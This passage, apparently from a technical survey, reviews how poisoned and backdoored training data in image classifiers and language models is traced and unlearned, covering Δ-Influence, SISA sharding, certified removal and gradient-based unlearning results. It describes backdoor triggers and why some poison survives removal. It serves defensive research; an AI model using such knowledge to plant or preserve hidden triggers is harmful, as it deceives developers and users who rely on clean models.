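Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, returned to influence functions but measured how a training example's score changes when the affected picture and its label are altered. They blur, rotate or otherwise transform the picture in a standard way, and replace the wrong label with a random one. They then compute each training example's influence on this altered pair and subtract its influence on the original. A poisoned example supports the attacker's label, not a random one, so its score falls. The scores of clean examples show no clear trend.

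The scores of some clean examples also fall by chance, so Li and colleagues repeat the comparison with several alterations and flag an example only if its score falls past a threshold in nearly all of them, usually all but one. Their printed formula uses Koh and Liang's sign convention, under which the poison's scores should rise, but they describe a fall, which matches the convention used here.

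They tested the method on ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, using CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and 125 or 350 in CIFAR-100. The attacks were a *BadNets* corner patch, Witches' Brew, and a "frequency trigger", which is a faint pattern spread over the whole image.

The researchers also ran five other detection methods for comparison. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for unusual groups in the network's last hidden layer. A frequency detector looks for traces that artificial patterns leave in an image. EK-FAC and TRAK estimate influence in large networks, and here they flag examples with high scores directly. Δ-Influence also uses EK-FAC to compute its scores. The table gives recall, then precision, on CIFAR-10.

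| Method | Frequency trigger | Witches' Brew | *BadNets* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 99.1% / 2.2% | 93.4% / 2.1% | 94.9% / 2.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 88.3% / 1.3% | 96.8% / 1.4% | 88.3% / 3.6% |
| Frequency detector | 3.2% / 0.4% | 93.6% / 10.2% | 72.3% / 8.0% |
| TRAK | 70.6% / 1.4% | 49.8% / 1.0% | 93.6% / 1.9% |
| EK-FAC | 100% / 2.9% | 17.4% / 0.8% | 67.1% / 2.8% |
| Δ-Influence | 100% / 13.3% | 19.4% / 3.3% | 99.1% / 17.6% |

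Li and colleagues then retrained without the flagged examples. With Δ-Influence, the attack success rate fell below 5% for all six combinations of attack and dataset. With the next best methods, activation clustering and EK-FAC, it fell that low for three of the six. However, Δ-Influence flagged about 3,800 images to find the 500 with the frequency trigger. The researchers write that Δ-Influence always had the highest precision, but the frequency detector had higher precision against Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10.

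In that case, Δ-Influence found only about 97 of the 500 poisoned pictures, yet retraining without the flagged set stopped the attack completely. When the researchers instead removed the 400 or so poisoned pictures it had missed, the attack still worked every time. Apparently a few pictures caused nearly all the damage. The comparison is not quite even, because the flagged set also contained thousands of clean pictures. Each Witches' Brew attack also has only one target, so with three runs per setting, the success rates are based on very few cases.

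Li and colleagues also compared five ways of removing the flagged examples, including retraining. Retraining and continued training on the retain set both removed the poison with little loss of accuracy, but continued training took less computation. SCRUB deliberately raises the model's error on the forget set, while SSD weakens the parameters that matter most to that set. Both removed the poison but reduced accuracy more. BadT, which trains the model to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set, failed to remove the poison.

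The method still needs a suitable threshold. Li and colleagues chose theirs on a small validation set by weighing correct detections against false ones. This requires some examples already known to be poisoned, which a defender may not have.

### What each kind of error costs

An attack can survive retraining if some of the poison is missed. Recall is the same as the identified fraction α, and how high it must be depends on the attack. Shan and colleagues studied a face-recognition backdoor triggered by a pair of glasses, for which their method missed 2.9% of the poison. The missed pictures contributed little to the attack, since repeating it without them lowered its success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when the same number of random poisoned pictures were left out. Li and colleagues, however, found that a defender must remove nearly all the poison to stop the frequency trigger.

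Unlearning clean examples that were flagged by mistake lowers accuracy, because the model loses what it learned from them. Li and colleagues measured this with a *BadNets* attack on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. EK-FAC and Δ-Influence both found at least 99% of the poisoned images, but EK-FAC also flagged about 3,000 clean ones, against about 900 for Δ-Influence. After retraining, accuracy was 68.7% with EK-FAC's list and 79.7% with Δ-Influence's. Such mistakes do more damage with some approximate unlearning methods. When SCRUB unlearned the lists from three of the other detectors on the CIFAR datasets, the models did no better than untrained ones.

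A defender who has found several affected inputs can reduce these mistakes by treating examples as poisoned only if the method flags them for most of those inputs. Using five inputs instead of one raised the precision of Δ-Influence on the Imagenette backdoor from 49.0% to 66.7%.

Precision also depends on how rare the poison is. If a method finds all the poison and wrongly flags 1% of clean examples, its list will be about 92% poison when 5,000 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, but only about half poison when 500 are. With 250 poisoned examples in a million, the list will contain about 10,000 clean examples and be only 2.4% poison. Such a list may still be good enough for retraining, since losing 1% of the clean data does little harm, but it would be useless as evidence against whoever supplied the data.

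### Tracing a language model's behaviour

Several recent studies trace a language model's behaviour to its fine-tuning data. To reduce computation, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, left out the inverse Hessian, computed gradients only in the last four blocks of layers, and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. They could then process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 graphics processors.

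Reddy and colleagues tested accuracy on models that had begun giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects after being fine-tuned on insecure code. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure pieces of code by how closely the gradients of each piece matched those of the harmful answers. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure piece, the insecure piece scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% for a Qwen model. Guessing would give 50%. Neither result is accurate enough to pick a few hundred bad examples out of a million.

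At the same speed, processing a billion documents of similar length would take about 8,500 processor-hours, which is feasible for a large developer. Errors would be a bigger problem. Wrongly flagging 1% of the documents would mean 10 million false positives, while a backdoor may need only 250 poisoned documents.

A method can also do well on one test and badly on another. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test with 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of them poisoned by adding the trigger "TY" and altering the sentiment of the answer. Gradient-based methods did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were so similar. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal representations, achieved nearly 100% precision. But a method could score well on a test like this just by finding every example that contains the trigger. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) proposes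 a harder test, in which some harmless training examples also contain the trigger, but in a different context and with a correct answer. The test's measures include how often a tracing method wrongly flags these harmless examples.

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a system that traces poisoned files without using gradients. It starts from malicious code that a code-completion model has written. A second language model describes what makes the code unsafe, and a search program retrieves the training files most similar to it. The language model then judges whether each file does the same unsafe thing. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy and few false identifications across ten attacks, with 20 poisoned files and 80,000 clean ones in most tests. The approach relies on the poison resembling the bad output, so it would probably miss an attack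 like Witches' Brew, whose altered pictures need not look like the target.

### What the developer must have kept

A trace has to start from the exact input that caused the failure and the model's answer to it. Starting from a known poisoned training example instead is unreliable. When Li and colleagues tried this on the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, they found only 8.4% of the poisoned examples, and the attack still worked after retraining.

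Gradient-based tracing also requires the parameters of the model that failed. Reddy and colleagues found that gradient signals do not always transfer from one model to another, so a similar model may not be an adequate substitute. Gao and colleagues consider gradient-based methods impractical because large developers don't usually store gradients during training. But influence functions use gradients at the final parameters, and a developer can compute those gradients from the saved model and data.

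To trace a fault, the developer needs a saved copy of the data the model was trained on, including labels and captions. A list of web addresses is not enough because, as split-view poisoning shows, the content at an address can change.

Records of where each example came from make an incomplete trace more useful. If several flagged examples share a supplier, the developer can inspect everything else from that supplier and may find poison that the trace missed. Shan and colleagues warn that these records must be tamper-resistant, and that an attacker might construct a failure so that the trace leads to an innocent supplier. They recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action.

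In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send parameter updates to a central server, which never receives the examples. The method in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* therefore identifies participants instead of examples. It needs copies of the shared model and of each participant's updates from selected training rounds, so the operator must start saving them before anyone knows of an attack.

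## Retraining and exact unlearning

A model retrained from scratch without the suspect examples can't have learned anything from them. This holds for every kind of model and attack, and the defender doesn't have to understand how the poison worked. Researchers therefore judge methods that need less computation by how closely their results match those of retraining.

Two training runs on the same data produce different models, because training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order. So a difference in parameters between one unlearned model and one retrained model does not by itself show that unlearning failed. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore say that a method unlearns an example if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained without that example.

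### What retraining costs

Retraining a CIFAR-10 classifier is cheap enough that researchers do it routinely, but retraining a large language model costs far more. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and 246 million H100 processor-hours, enough to occupy 100,000 of these processors for more than three months. Epoch AI (2026) also finds that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year.

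Retraining would cost less than developing the original model because much of the research staff's work would carry over. Epoch AI attributes 29–49% of the cost of developing such models to these staff and nearly all the rest to hardware, which the developer would need again. If the defender later finds more poison, the developer has to retrain the new model too.

The compute needed for retraining also depends on where the poison entered. If all of it was in the fine-tuning data, the developer can repeat only the fine-tuning, starting from the pretrained model, which usually takes far less compute. If any was in the pretraining data, the developer has to retrain from scratch.

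### Retraining only the affected parts

Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the computation needed for retraining by limiting in advance how much of the system each example can influence. They call their method SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated" training.

The developer divides the training set into shards, with every example in exactly one shard, and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no information during training. An input receives the label predicted by the most models. To delete an example, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains that shard's model. The other models never used the example, so they don't need retraining. With 20 equal shards, one deletion takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining.

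The developer can also divide each shard into slices and add them to training one at a time. The model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on. Before adding each slice, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current parameters. If an example in the third slice must be removed, the developer restores the checkpoint saved before that slice was added and repeats the training from there without the example.

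Suppose a shard has four slices and the model makes the same number of passes through the data at each stage. The stages then take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of work, or 10 in total. Deleting an example from the first slice means repeating all 10 units, while deleting one from the second, third or fourth means repeating 9, 7 or 4, so the average is 7.5. The saving is modest because the last stages are the longest and nearly every deletion repeats them. Even with very many slices, the average only falls to two-thirds of the work of training the shard.

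Slices use extra storage but did not reduce accuracy once Bourtoule and colleagues adjusted the length of training. Shards can reduce accuracy because each model learns from less data. In tests with 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA deleted eight of 250,000 shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and 18 of about 600,000 pictures of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, deleting 39 pictures was only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the system's five best guesses fell by 19 percentage points. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so each shard contained only about 64 pictures per class.

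Starting from a network already trained on other images reduces this loss of accuracy. With ten shards, a CIFAR-100 classifier that started from an ImageNet network lost about four percentage points. But poison in the ImageNet data would then affect all ten models, because sharding only limits the spread of poison in the CIFAR-100 data.

### Why scattered poison defeats sharding

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy requests, which they expected to affect about one example in a million, and explicitly excluded poisoning from their scope. Poisoned examples are more numerous than that, and a defender usually wants to remove them all at once.

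Ignore the slices and suppose that *k* poisoned examples fall at random into 20 equal shards. A given shard escapes any one of them with probability 19/20, and escapes all of them with probability (19/20)^*k*. The expected share of shards to retrain is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/20)^*k*.

| Poisoned examples, *k* | Expected share of shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 250 | practically 100% |

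Bourtoule and colleagues derived the same formula for a batch of deletions, apart from a small correction for the deleted examples. They found the speed-up disappears once the number of deletions reaches about three times the number of shards. Sharding therefore makes single deletions much faster but does little to speed up the removal of scattered poison. Slicing doesn't solve this problem, because when a shard contains a dozen poisoned examples, one of them will probably be in an early slice.

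Using more shards would reduce the share that needs retraining, but it could also lower accuracy. With 1,000 shards, 250 scattered examples would affect about 22% of them, but each model would train on only a thousandth of the data. Even on simple tasks, Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy fall by more than five points when they used more than 20 shards.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the forget set contains only poison. Any clean examples in the set also count towards *k*. Tracing methods such as Δ-Influence can flag thousands of clean pictures, and a forget set that large would include examples from all 20 shards even if the attacker had poisoned only a few.

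Poison is easier to contain if the developer assigns examples to shards by source instead of at random. If a company buys fine-tuning data from 20 contractors and gives each contractor its own shard, it has to retrain only one of 20 models when one contractor turns out to be malicious. The attacker also controls only one vote in 20, and some robust training methods use this limit.

This works only if the company recorded the sources before training and the attacker used just one of them. An attacker who opens many accounts or buys many expired domains can spread the poison across shards again. Grouping can also reduce accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues tested a related arrangement that puts the examples people are most likely to withdraw into a few small shards. Accuracy on the house numbers was 94.4%, compared with 95.7% for random shards. Single-source shards could reduce accuracy further,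 since one contractor's examples may cover only part of the task.

### Designs that avoid or replay training

Cao and Yang could delete an example from naive Bayes by subtracting it from a few counts. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics*, revive this idea for a wider range of tasks. Their predictor has a small fixed part that captures the general structure of the data, and a larger part that stores local corrections as sums. Deleting an example usually means subtracting its contribution from the sums, but with a probability they set at 0.5%, it requires rebuilding the whole predictor.

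The main version came within two percentage points of SISA's accuracy on 11 of 15 image, text and tabular datasets. On datasets with few classes, its deletions were on average 4 to 483 times as fast as SISA's, including rebuilds. A stricter version removes every trace of an input but loses more accuracy. Each deletion has a small chance of requiring a rebuild. If that chance applies independently to each of 250 poison deletions, the chance of at least one rebuild is about 71%.

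These systems predict a label or a number. Exact deletion is harder in a language model, where running 20 separately trained models for every answer would take a lot of computation. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) aims for exact deletion in billion-parameter models through deterministic replay. The developer records every random choice during training. To delete an example, the developer restores a checkpoint from before the model saw it and repeats the rest of the run without it.

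Replay saves a lot of computation when the example to be removed came late in training. If the poison is scattered, the developer has to restart from before the earliest poisoned example. When 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through a run that uses each document once, the first will appear on average 0.4% of the way in, so the developer has to repeat almost the whole run.

*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) instead uses a model that reads from a memory containing a separate key for each training example. Deleting an example means deleting its key, which needs no retraining. The paper classes its method as approximate, so the method lacks the assurance that retraining provides.

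### Approximate removal with a proof

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, accept a small difference from retraining in exchange for speed, but prove a limit on the difference. Let *M* be the removal procedure. Because training involves chance, both removal and retraining can produce many different models. Certified removal guarantees that, for every set *T* of possible models,

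e^−ε ≤ P(*M*(*A*(*D*)) ∈ *T*) / P(*A*(*R*) ∈ *T*) ≤ e^ε.

If ε = 0, the two probabilities are equal, as in exact unlearning. If ε = 0.1, they differ by at most about 10%, and if ε = 1, by at most a factor of 2.7. A looser version allows these limits to fail with a small probability δ. With this guarantee, someone who examines the model can't tell with much confidence whether the deleted data was ever in the training set.

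The procedure uses the same mathematics as influence functions, but to change the model instead of scoring examples. Leaving aside a term that discourages large parameters, it removes an example *z* by the step

θ⁻ = θ̂ + *H*_R⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ̂; *z*),

where *H*_R is the Hessian of the total error on the retain set. In the earlier model with 99 points at 0 and one poisoned point at 100, training settled at θ = 1. Here *H*_R is 99 and the poisoned point's gradient is −99, so the step moves θ from 1 to exactly 0, the value that retraining would give.

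The step is exact in this case because the curvature of the error is the same everywhere. In logistic regression, a common classifier, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so the step slightly misses the new minimum. The remaining gradient could reveal something about the deleted example. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit on this gradient and, before training, add a random term to the objective that is large enough to hide a gradient of that size.

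Each removal uses up part of the error that the noise can hide, and when the total exceeds this budget, the developer must retrain from scratch. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2022), in *Hard to Forget*, show that an attacker can supply examples designed to exhaust the budget. Removing many examples together can also use it up faster. The worst-case bound on the error grows in proportion to the number of examples when the developer removes them one at a time, but with the square of the number when they are removed together. For 250 examples, the bound is roughly 250 times the single-example bound if they are removed one at a time and 62,500 times if they are removed together. Guo and colleagues found that oddly shaped digits needed larger corrections than typical ones, so unusual poison may use up the budget quickly.

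In a test on a million pictures of scenes, removal took 0.48 seconds, against 124 seconds for retraining. The model could support more than 10,000 removals before it needed retraining, but its accuracy was 83.3% instead of 88.6%. This loss of accuracy is less worthwhile for a defender against poisoning than for a privacy officer, because the noise hides whether the deleted data was ever there, and the defender only wants the attacker's behaviour gone.

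### Why the proof doesn't carry over to deep networks

Like the influence formula, the proof requires that the error be convex, shaped like a single bowl, and that training reached its lowest point. It also assumes that each example's gradient is bounded and that the curvature changes at a limited rate. Logistic regression can meet these conditions. Retraining a deep network without some examples might lead to a different low point, which a calculation made around the old one can't predict.

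Guo and colleagues got round this by extracting image features with a fixed network and applying certified removal only to a linear classifier on top. The guarantee doesn't cover the separate, public data used to train the network. This matters for poisoning because a backdoor in the early layers can survive changes to the last ones, as with the *BadNets* road-sign network.

Zhang and colleagues tried in 2024 to extend the proof to whole networks by adding a constant λ to the curvature in every direction, as *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains. The correction then remains well defined even where the surface curves downwards. However, a large λ shortens the step. In the one-parameter model, setting λ = 99 would double the curvature and move θ only halfway, to 0.5.

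Other methods continue training on the retain set while adding noise. Many of the proofs need a smoothness constant, a limit on how fast the gradient can change. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the developer must know this constant to choose how much noise to add, which effectively rules out modern networks. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, some newer methods avoid this requirement by combining noisy fine-tuning with special handling of the gradients. The survey still describes non-convexity as a key barrier.

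Much of the recent theory is limited to convex models. *Certified Unlearning in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) leaves the non-convex case to future work. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) says its proofs should extend to some non-convex models if the loss minimum after removal lies in the same basin as before. That assumption is doubtful when an attacker chose the removed examples to shift the model.

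*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) removes the need for the old and new models to be close, though its working examples are still linear models. It also proves that removal is easy when the corrected model does well on the deleted data. Legitimate personal data often meets this condition, but mislabelled poison does not, because the corrected model's predictions should differ from the attacker's labels.

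### Poison outside the forget set

These methods remove only what is in the forget set. SISA leaves undiscovered poison in the shards it retrains and in those it doesn't. A certificate compares the result with *A*(*R*), so if *R* still contains poison, the certificate can be valid for a model with a working backdoor. Full retraining satisfies the definition with ε = 0, so even the networks that stayed corrupted after Goel and colleagues retrained them would have met it.

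## Approximate unlearning when all the poison is known

If a defender has flagged every poisoned example and nothing else, retraining on *R* would give the clean reference model. Approximate methods are meant to come close to that model with a small fraction of the computation that retraining needs.

### How the methods change the model

The simplest method is to keep training the poisoned model on the retain set. Each step is an ordinary training step,

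θ ← θ − η*g*_R,

where *g*_R is the gradient of the average error on *R* and η is the step size. Because *D* and *R* differ by only a few examples, the best parameters for one should be close to the best for the other. This works in the earlier one-parameter model. Without the poisoned point at 100, the 99 points at 0 pull θ from 1 back to 0.

Further training fails if the clean data do not affect what the model learned from the poison. For example, suppose a mail filter gives each email the score *ua* + *vt*, where *a* is 1 for an advertisement, *t* is 1 if the email contains the trigger "zephyr", and each is otherwise 0. Spam should score 1 and legitimate mail 0. The clean advertisements never contain "zephyr", so training on them sets *u* to 1. The attacker's advertisements contain it and are labelled "legitimate", which requires *u* + *v* = 0 and so sets *v* to −1.

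On any clean email, *t* is 0, so the gradient for *v*, which is the filter's error multiplied by *t*, is also 0. Any amount of further training on clean email therefore leaves *v* at −1, and the backdoor survives. If the filter is instead retrained from scratch, starting from *v* = 0, then *v* stays at 0 and the filter blocks the attacker's mail.

Noisy training adds a small random number to each parameter's gradient at every step. Training on clean data corrects the noise in parameters that affect the output on clean examples, while the other parameters drift. In the filter, *v* would drift away from −1, but nothing would push it towards 0.

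Gradient ascent uses only the forget set. It reverses the sign of the training step, θ ← θ + η*g*_F, to raise the error on the poisoned examples. An early version stored the parameter changes from the original training run and undid those that involved the forget set. Storing the changes took 428 gigabytes for one small image classifier in *MUBox*, so the usual version computes new gradients from the finished model.

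Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. In the one-parameter model, the poisoned point's gradient is θ − 100. With a step size of 0.01, the first step moves θ from 1 to 0.01, almost the right value. The second step moves it to −0.99, about as wrong as it was at the start, and the third moves it to −2.00.

NegGrad+ combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. It minimises

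β*L*_R − (1 − β)*L*_F,

where *L*_R and *L*_F are the average errors on the two sets and β is a weight between 0 and 1. In the one-parameter model, this has a resting point at θ = −100(1 − β)/(2β − 1) as long as β is above one half. With β = 0.999 the resting point is −0.1, close to the right answer, but with β = 0.9 it is −12.5. With β at one half or below, θ runs away as it does under plain ascent. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes methods based on ascent and descent as the most direct and widely used approach for language models.

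Two other methods change only the last *k* layers of the network. EUk retrains those layers from scratch on the retain set, while CFk continues training them from their current values. Neither method can therefore remove a trigger detector in an earlier layer, such as the one that formed in the first layer of the *BadNets* digit classifier.

SCRUB uses the poisoned model as a teacher and trains a second model, the student. Let *K*(*x*) measure how much their output probabilities for an input *x* differ, with 0 meaning that they agree. The student minimises

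average over *R* of [*K*(*x*) + ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*)] − average over *F* of *K*(*x*).

The student model is trained to match both the teacher's outputs and the correct labels on the retain set, and to produce different outputs from the teacher's on the forget set. If the teacher is poisoned, matching its outputs may also preserve some of its mistakes.

### An early test on flipped labels

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, corrected poisoned examples instead of deleting them. For each mislabelled example *z*, they made a copy *z̃* with the right label and changed the parameters by

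−τ[Σ ∇ℓ(θ; *z̃*) − Σ ∇ℓ(θ; *z*)],

where τ is a step size. This "first-order" update lowers the error on the corrected copies and raises it on the mislabelled originals. A "second-order" version replaces τ with the inverse Hessian, as in influence functions. Both versions require the correct labels, which people can usually supply once they know which examples to check.

They tested the updates on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 1.8 million parameters and an accuracy of 87%. Swapping labels between pairs of classes, such as cats and trucks, lowered the accuracy by about ten percentage points on average. With 2,500 swapped labels, both updates came close to restoring the original accuracy, and so did one more round of training on the corrected data. The first-order update and the extra training took about ten seconds each, compared with more than 15 minutes for retraining.

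The results worsened as the number of swapped labels grew, and with 10,000 swapped labels, neither the updates nor the extra training repaired the model enough. Warnecke and colleagues updated only the network's final layers, which may have limited how much damage the updates could undo.

### A test on indiscriminate poison

Flipped labels are easy to counteract because the remaining pictures of cats are still labelled "cat". Pawelczyk and colleagues tried attacks designed to do more damage with fewer examples. They gave the complete forget set to eight methods. These were SSD, which weakens selected parameters, and the seven methods described so far other than Warnecke and colleagues' updates.

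They used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, an older language model, on IMDb film reviews. In the main tests, 1.5% of the training data was poisoned. Each method could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training, which meant ten passes through the data for ResNet-18 and one for GPT-2. The researchers considered this generous, since a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money.

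For indiscriminate poisoning, they used gradient cancelling on ResNet-18. The table shows test accuracy after ten passes.

| Model | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 81.67% | 69.62% |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24% | 89.24% |
| Further training on the retain set | 87.71% | 86.69% |
| SCRUB | 85.48% | 84.15% |
| CFk | 71.20% | 63.80% |
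| EUk | 49.90% | 43.26% |
| Gradient ascent | 10% | 10% |
| NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% |

With 1,250 poisoned images, further training recovered 87% of the accuracy lost to the attack. Most of this recovery came in the first two passes, which brought accuracy to 83.48%, and the last two passes added only 0.24 points. SCRUB recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy. The paper's text describes SCRUB as failing completely against this attack, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own figures.

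Further training is well suited to countering this attack. Once the defender removes the poisoned examples, nothing cancels the clean gradients, and they can move the model away from its bad parameters.

CFk and EUk left the model less accurate than before. In a separate test where the poison was harmless noise, EUk kept accuracy near 89%, so retraining the last three layers isn't harmful in itself. The attack had probably damaged the earlier layers too, so the new final layers had to work with poor features. EUk's accuracy was still rising after ten passes, so unfinished training may also explain some of its drop in accuracy.

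Gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced the model's accuracy to chance on ten classes. The paper's column heading groups noisy training with these methods, but the caption mentions only gradient ascent and NegGrad+. A likely cause of the collapse is that Pawelczyk and colleagues let the attacker change the poisoned pictures without limit, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. Extreme inputs can produce very large gradients, and even a small step along them may wreck a network.

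The paper also lists the retrained model's accuracy for each number of passes, from 87.04% after two to 89.24% after ten. It doesn't explain these figures. If they come from new models trained for only that many passes, retraining beat every approximate method for the same amount of computation.

### Targeted poison and backdoors

Targeted poison barely affects ordinary accuracy, so it causes few errors on the remaining clean data for unlearning to correct. Pawelczyk and colleagues altered 750 CIFAR-10 pictures using the method from *Witches' Brew*, then checked whether unlearning stopped ResNet-18 from misclassifying the chosen target.

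CFk, EUk and further training kept the model accurate but had little or no effect on the attack. SCRUB and NegGrad+ also failed to stop it. Gradient ascent is harder to judge. According to the main text, it alleviated the attack on ResNet-18, and the appendix describes it as somewhat effective, but the caption of the results chart says that no method removed the poison.

These statements are compatible if "removed" means matching a retrained model in both accuracy and predictions on the targets. Gradient ascent reduced the misclassification, but it also lowered test accuracy by well over 10%. This trade-off is to be expected with clean-label poison, because an altered picture of a truck still carries the label "truck", so raising the error on it trains the model to misclassify trucks. In this test, all 750 altered pictures came from a single class and made up 15% of that class's training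 pictures.

The evidence about targeted poison is also thin, because the attack itself failed on 71.2% of the 100 targets the researchers tried. That left only about 29 on which they could test unlearning.

The backdoor test used GPT-2 and the trigger "Disney". Of the 25,000 training reviews, 355 contained the word, and the researchers poisoned all 355. They then tested the model on the 58 test reviews that mention Disney. The chart for this test leaves out SCRUB and SSD, and none of the six methods it covers removed the backdoor. Gradient ascent, which had helped on ResNet-18, brought no similar improvement.

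EUk did worst. Afterwards the model got none of the ordinary test reviews right, and the attack still scored 100%. Pawelczyk and colleagues suspect that retraining the final layers from scratch ruined the model's ability to produce text. EUk caused no such collapse on a version of GPT-2 that picks a label instead of writing one.

The results for targeted poison conflict with those from the Δ-Influence experiments, where both continued training and SCRUB removed Witches' Brew poison. This may be partly because the forget sets in those experiments also contained thousands of clean pictures. The settings may matter too, since a larger step size moves the model further in the same number of passes. Both studies also tested few targets.

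### Why the poison stays

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that poison moves a model further than ordinary data does, so removing it takes more steps than the computing budget allows. To test this, they trained a logistic regression classifier on features from a clean ResNet-18, with 384 poisoned examples in its training set. They retrained it without the poison and added up the changes in all the parameters. For both indiscriminate and targeted poison, the total was much larger than when they removed 384 random clean examples.

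Their other explanation is that poison moves the model in directions that clean-data gradients don't reach, as with *v* in the mail filter. A defender could overcome distance alone with more training, but if direction is the problem, no amount of training on clean data will help, and the method has to use the poisoned examples.

They tested this on a linear regression with 10,000 artificial data points. Each point had 1,000 coordinates, but only the first 50 carried useful information. They used gradient cancelling to create 1,000 poisoned points. Removing these moved the parameters about as far as removing 3,200 clean points did. Training steps on clean data were almost at right angles to the movement needed to undo the poison.

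Both experiments used linear models because their loss has a single minimum, which let the researchers measure exactly how far and in which direction the parameters should move. The ResNet-18 results suggest that deep networks behave differently. The test of direction used gradient cancelling, but in ResNet-18 this was the attack that further training on clean data undid best. In the artificial data, 950 of the coordinates hardly vary, so the clean points have almost no effect on the corresponding parameters. The damaged network, however, made mistakes on ordinary pictures, and clean training examples can correct those mistakes.

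Direction is a more convincing explanation for backdoors, and an experiment on a real network offers some indirect support. Warnecke and colleagues inserted many copies of a sentence containing a made-up telephone number into *Alice in Wonderland*, then trained a language model of 3.3 million parameters on the text. The model memorised the number. They then replaced the number in the text with ordinary words and tried to make the model forget it.

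The researchers measured memorisation with a score that is high when the model assigns the number a much higher probability than other numbers of the same length. For a 15-digit number, another pass through the corrected text reduced the average score from 109 to 50, though results varied widely between runs. They say that further passes would not easily solve the problem. Their first-order update, which uses the memorised sentences directly, reduced the score to practically zero.

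A telephone number resembles a backdoor, though it is not an attack, in that almost nothing else in the training text concerns it. The German backdoor behaved similarly, fading slowly during training on clean text but quickly during training on examples that directly opposed it.

### Easier poison in larger amounts

*MUBox*, by Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, gives a more favourable picture of unlearning. It tests how well 23 methods remove poison from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, again with a complete forget set. It uses the settings recommended in each method's original paper.

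The backdoor test used 5,000 training pictures that had a small patch added and their labels changed to class zero. Most methods, including SCRUB and SSD, reduced the attack success rate to a low level and kept clean accuracy high. In another test, SCRUB took about 3% as long as retraining.

Five methods failed. L-CODEC made the model put nearly every picture into class zero, which cut clean accuracy to 10% and raised the attack success rate to almost 100%. The other four were entries in a 2023 unlearning competition. One left an attack success rate of 35%, and the other three also left high rates, although they had done well at making models forget flipped labels.

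For the label-flipping test, the researchers swapped labels between pairs of classes. They measured test accuracy and how many of the flipped training pictures, as a share, the model still gave the attacker's label. With 2,500 flipped labels, Warnecke and colleagues' two updates restored accuracy but left that share high. ℓ₁-sparsity, which trains on the retain set while penalising large parameters, did the same. SCRUB and four other methods did best on both measures combined.

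With 5,000 flipped labels, the researchers list both updates among the effective methods and consider ℓ₁-sparsity the best. It is strange for a method to fail with less poison and succeed with more. The researchers conclude that methods behave inconsistently when removing poison. This may be partly because most of the original papers chose their settings for other tasks, such as deleting random examples.

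The two studies have no attack in common, so their results don't directly contradict each other. *MUBox* used visible patches and wrong labels, and poisoned up to 10% of the training set. Pawelczyk and colleagues used at most 2.5% poison, and their targeted attack kept every label correct. Raising the error on the forget set pushes the model away from the labels given there, which is the desired effect when those labels are wrong but not when they are correct.

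Pawelczyk and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results with SSD, which had removed some backdoors in earlier studies but failed in their tests. They attribute the difference to their attacks being more adversarial. A defender can't assume that a method that removes patches will also remove a subtler attack, and the attacker chooses which to use.

### Newer methods and larger models

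Some later methods try to prevent gradient ascent from destroying the model. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies ascent to models that summarise text. It uses a step size ten times smaller than in fine-tuning and stops after at most 50 steps. Every ten steps, it scores the model's summaries of 500 clean documents against reference summaries. If the score has dropped below 95% of its original value, the program restores the previous checkpoint.

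With these precautions, the score for clean summaries fell by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the rule protects only the model's performance on clean text. It can stop unlearning before the poison is gone or let it continue afterwards, so the defender must still test for the attack separately.

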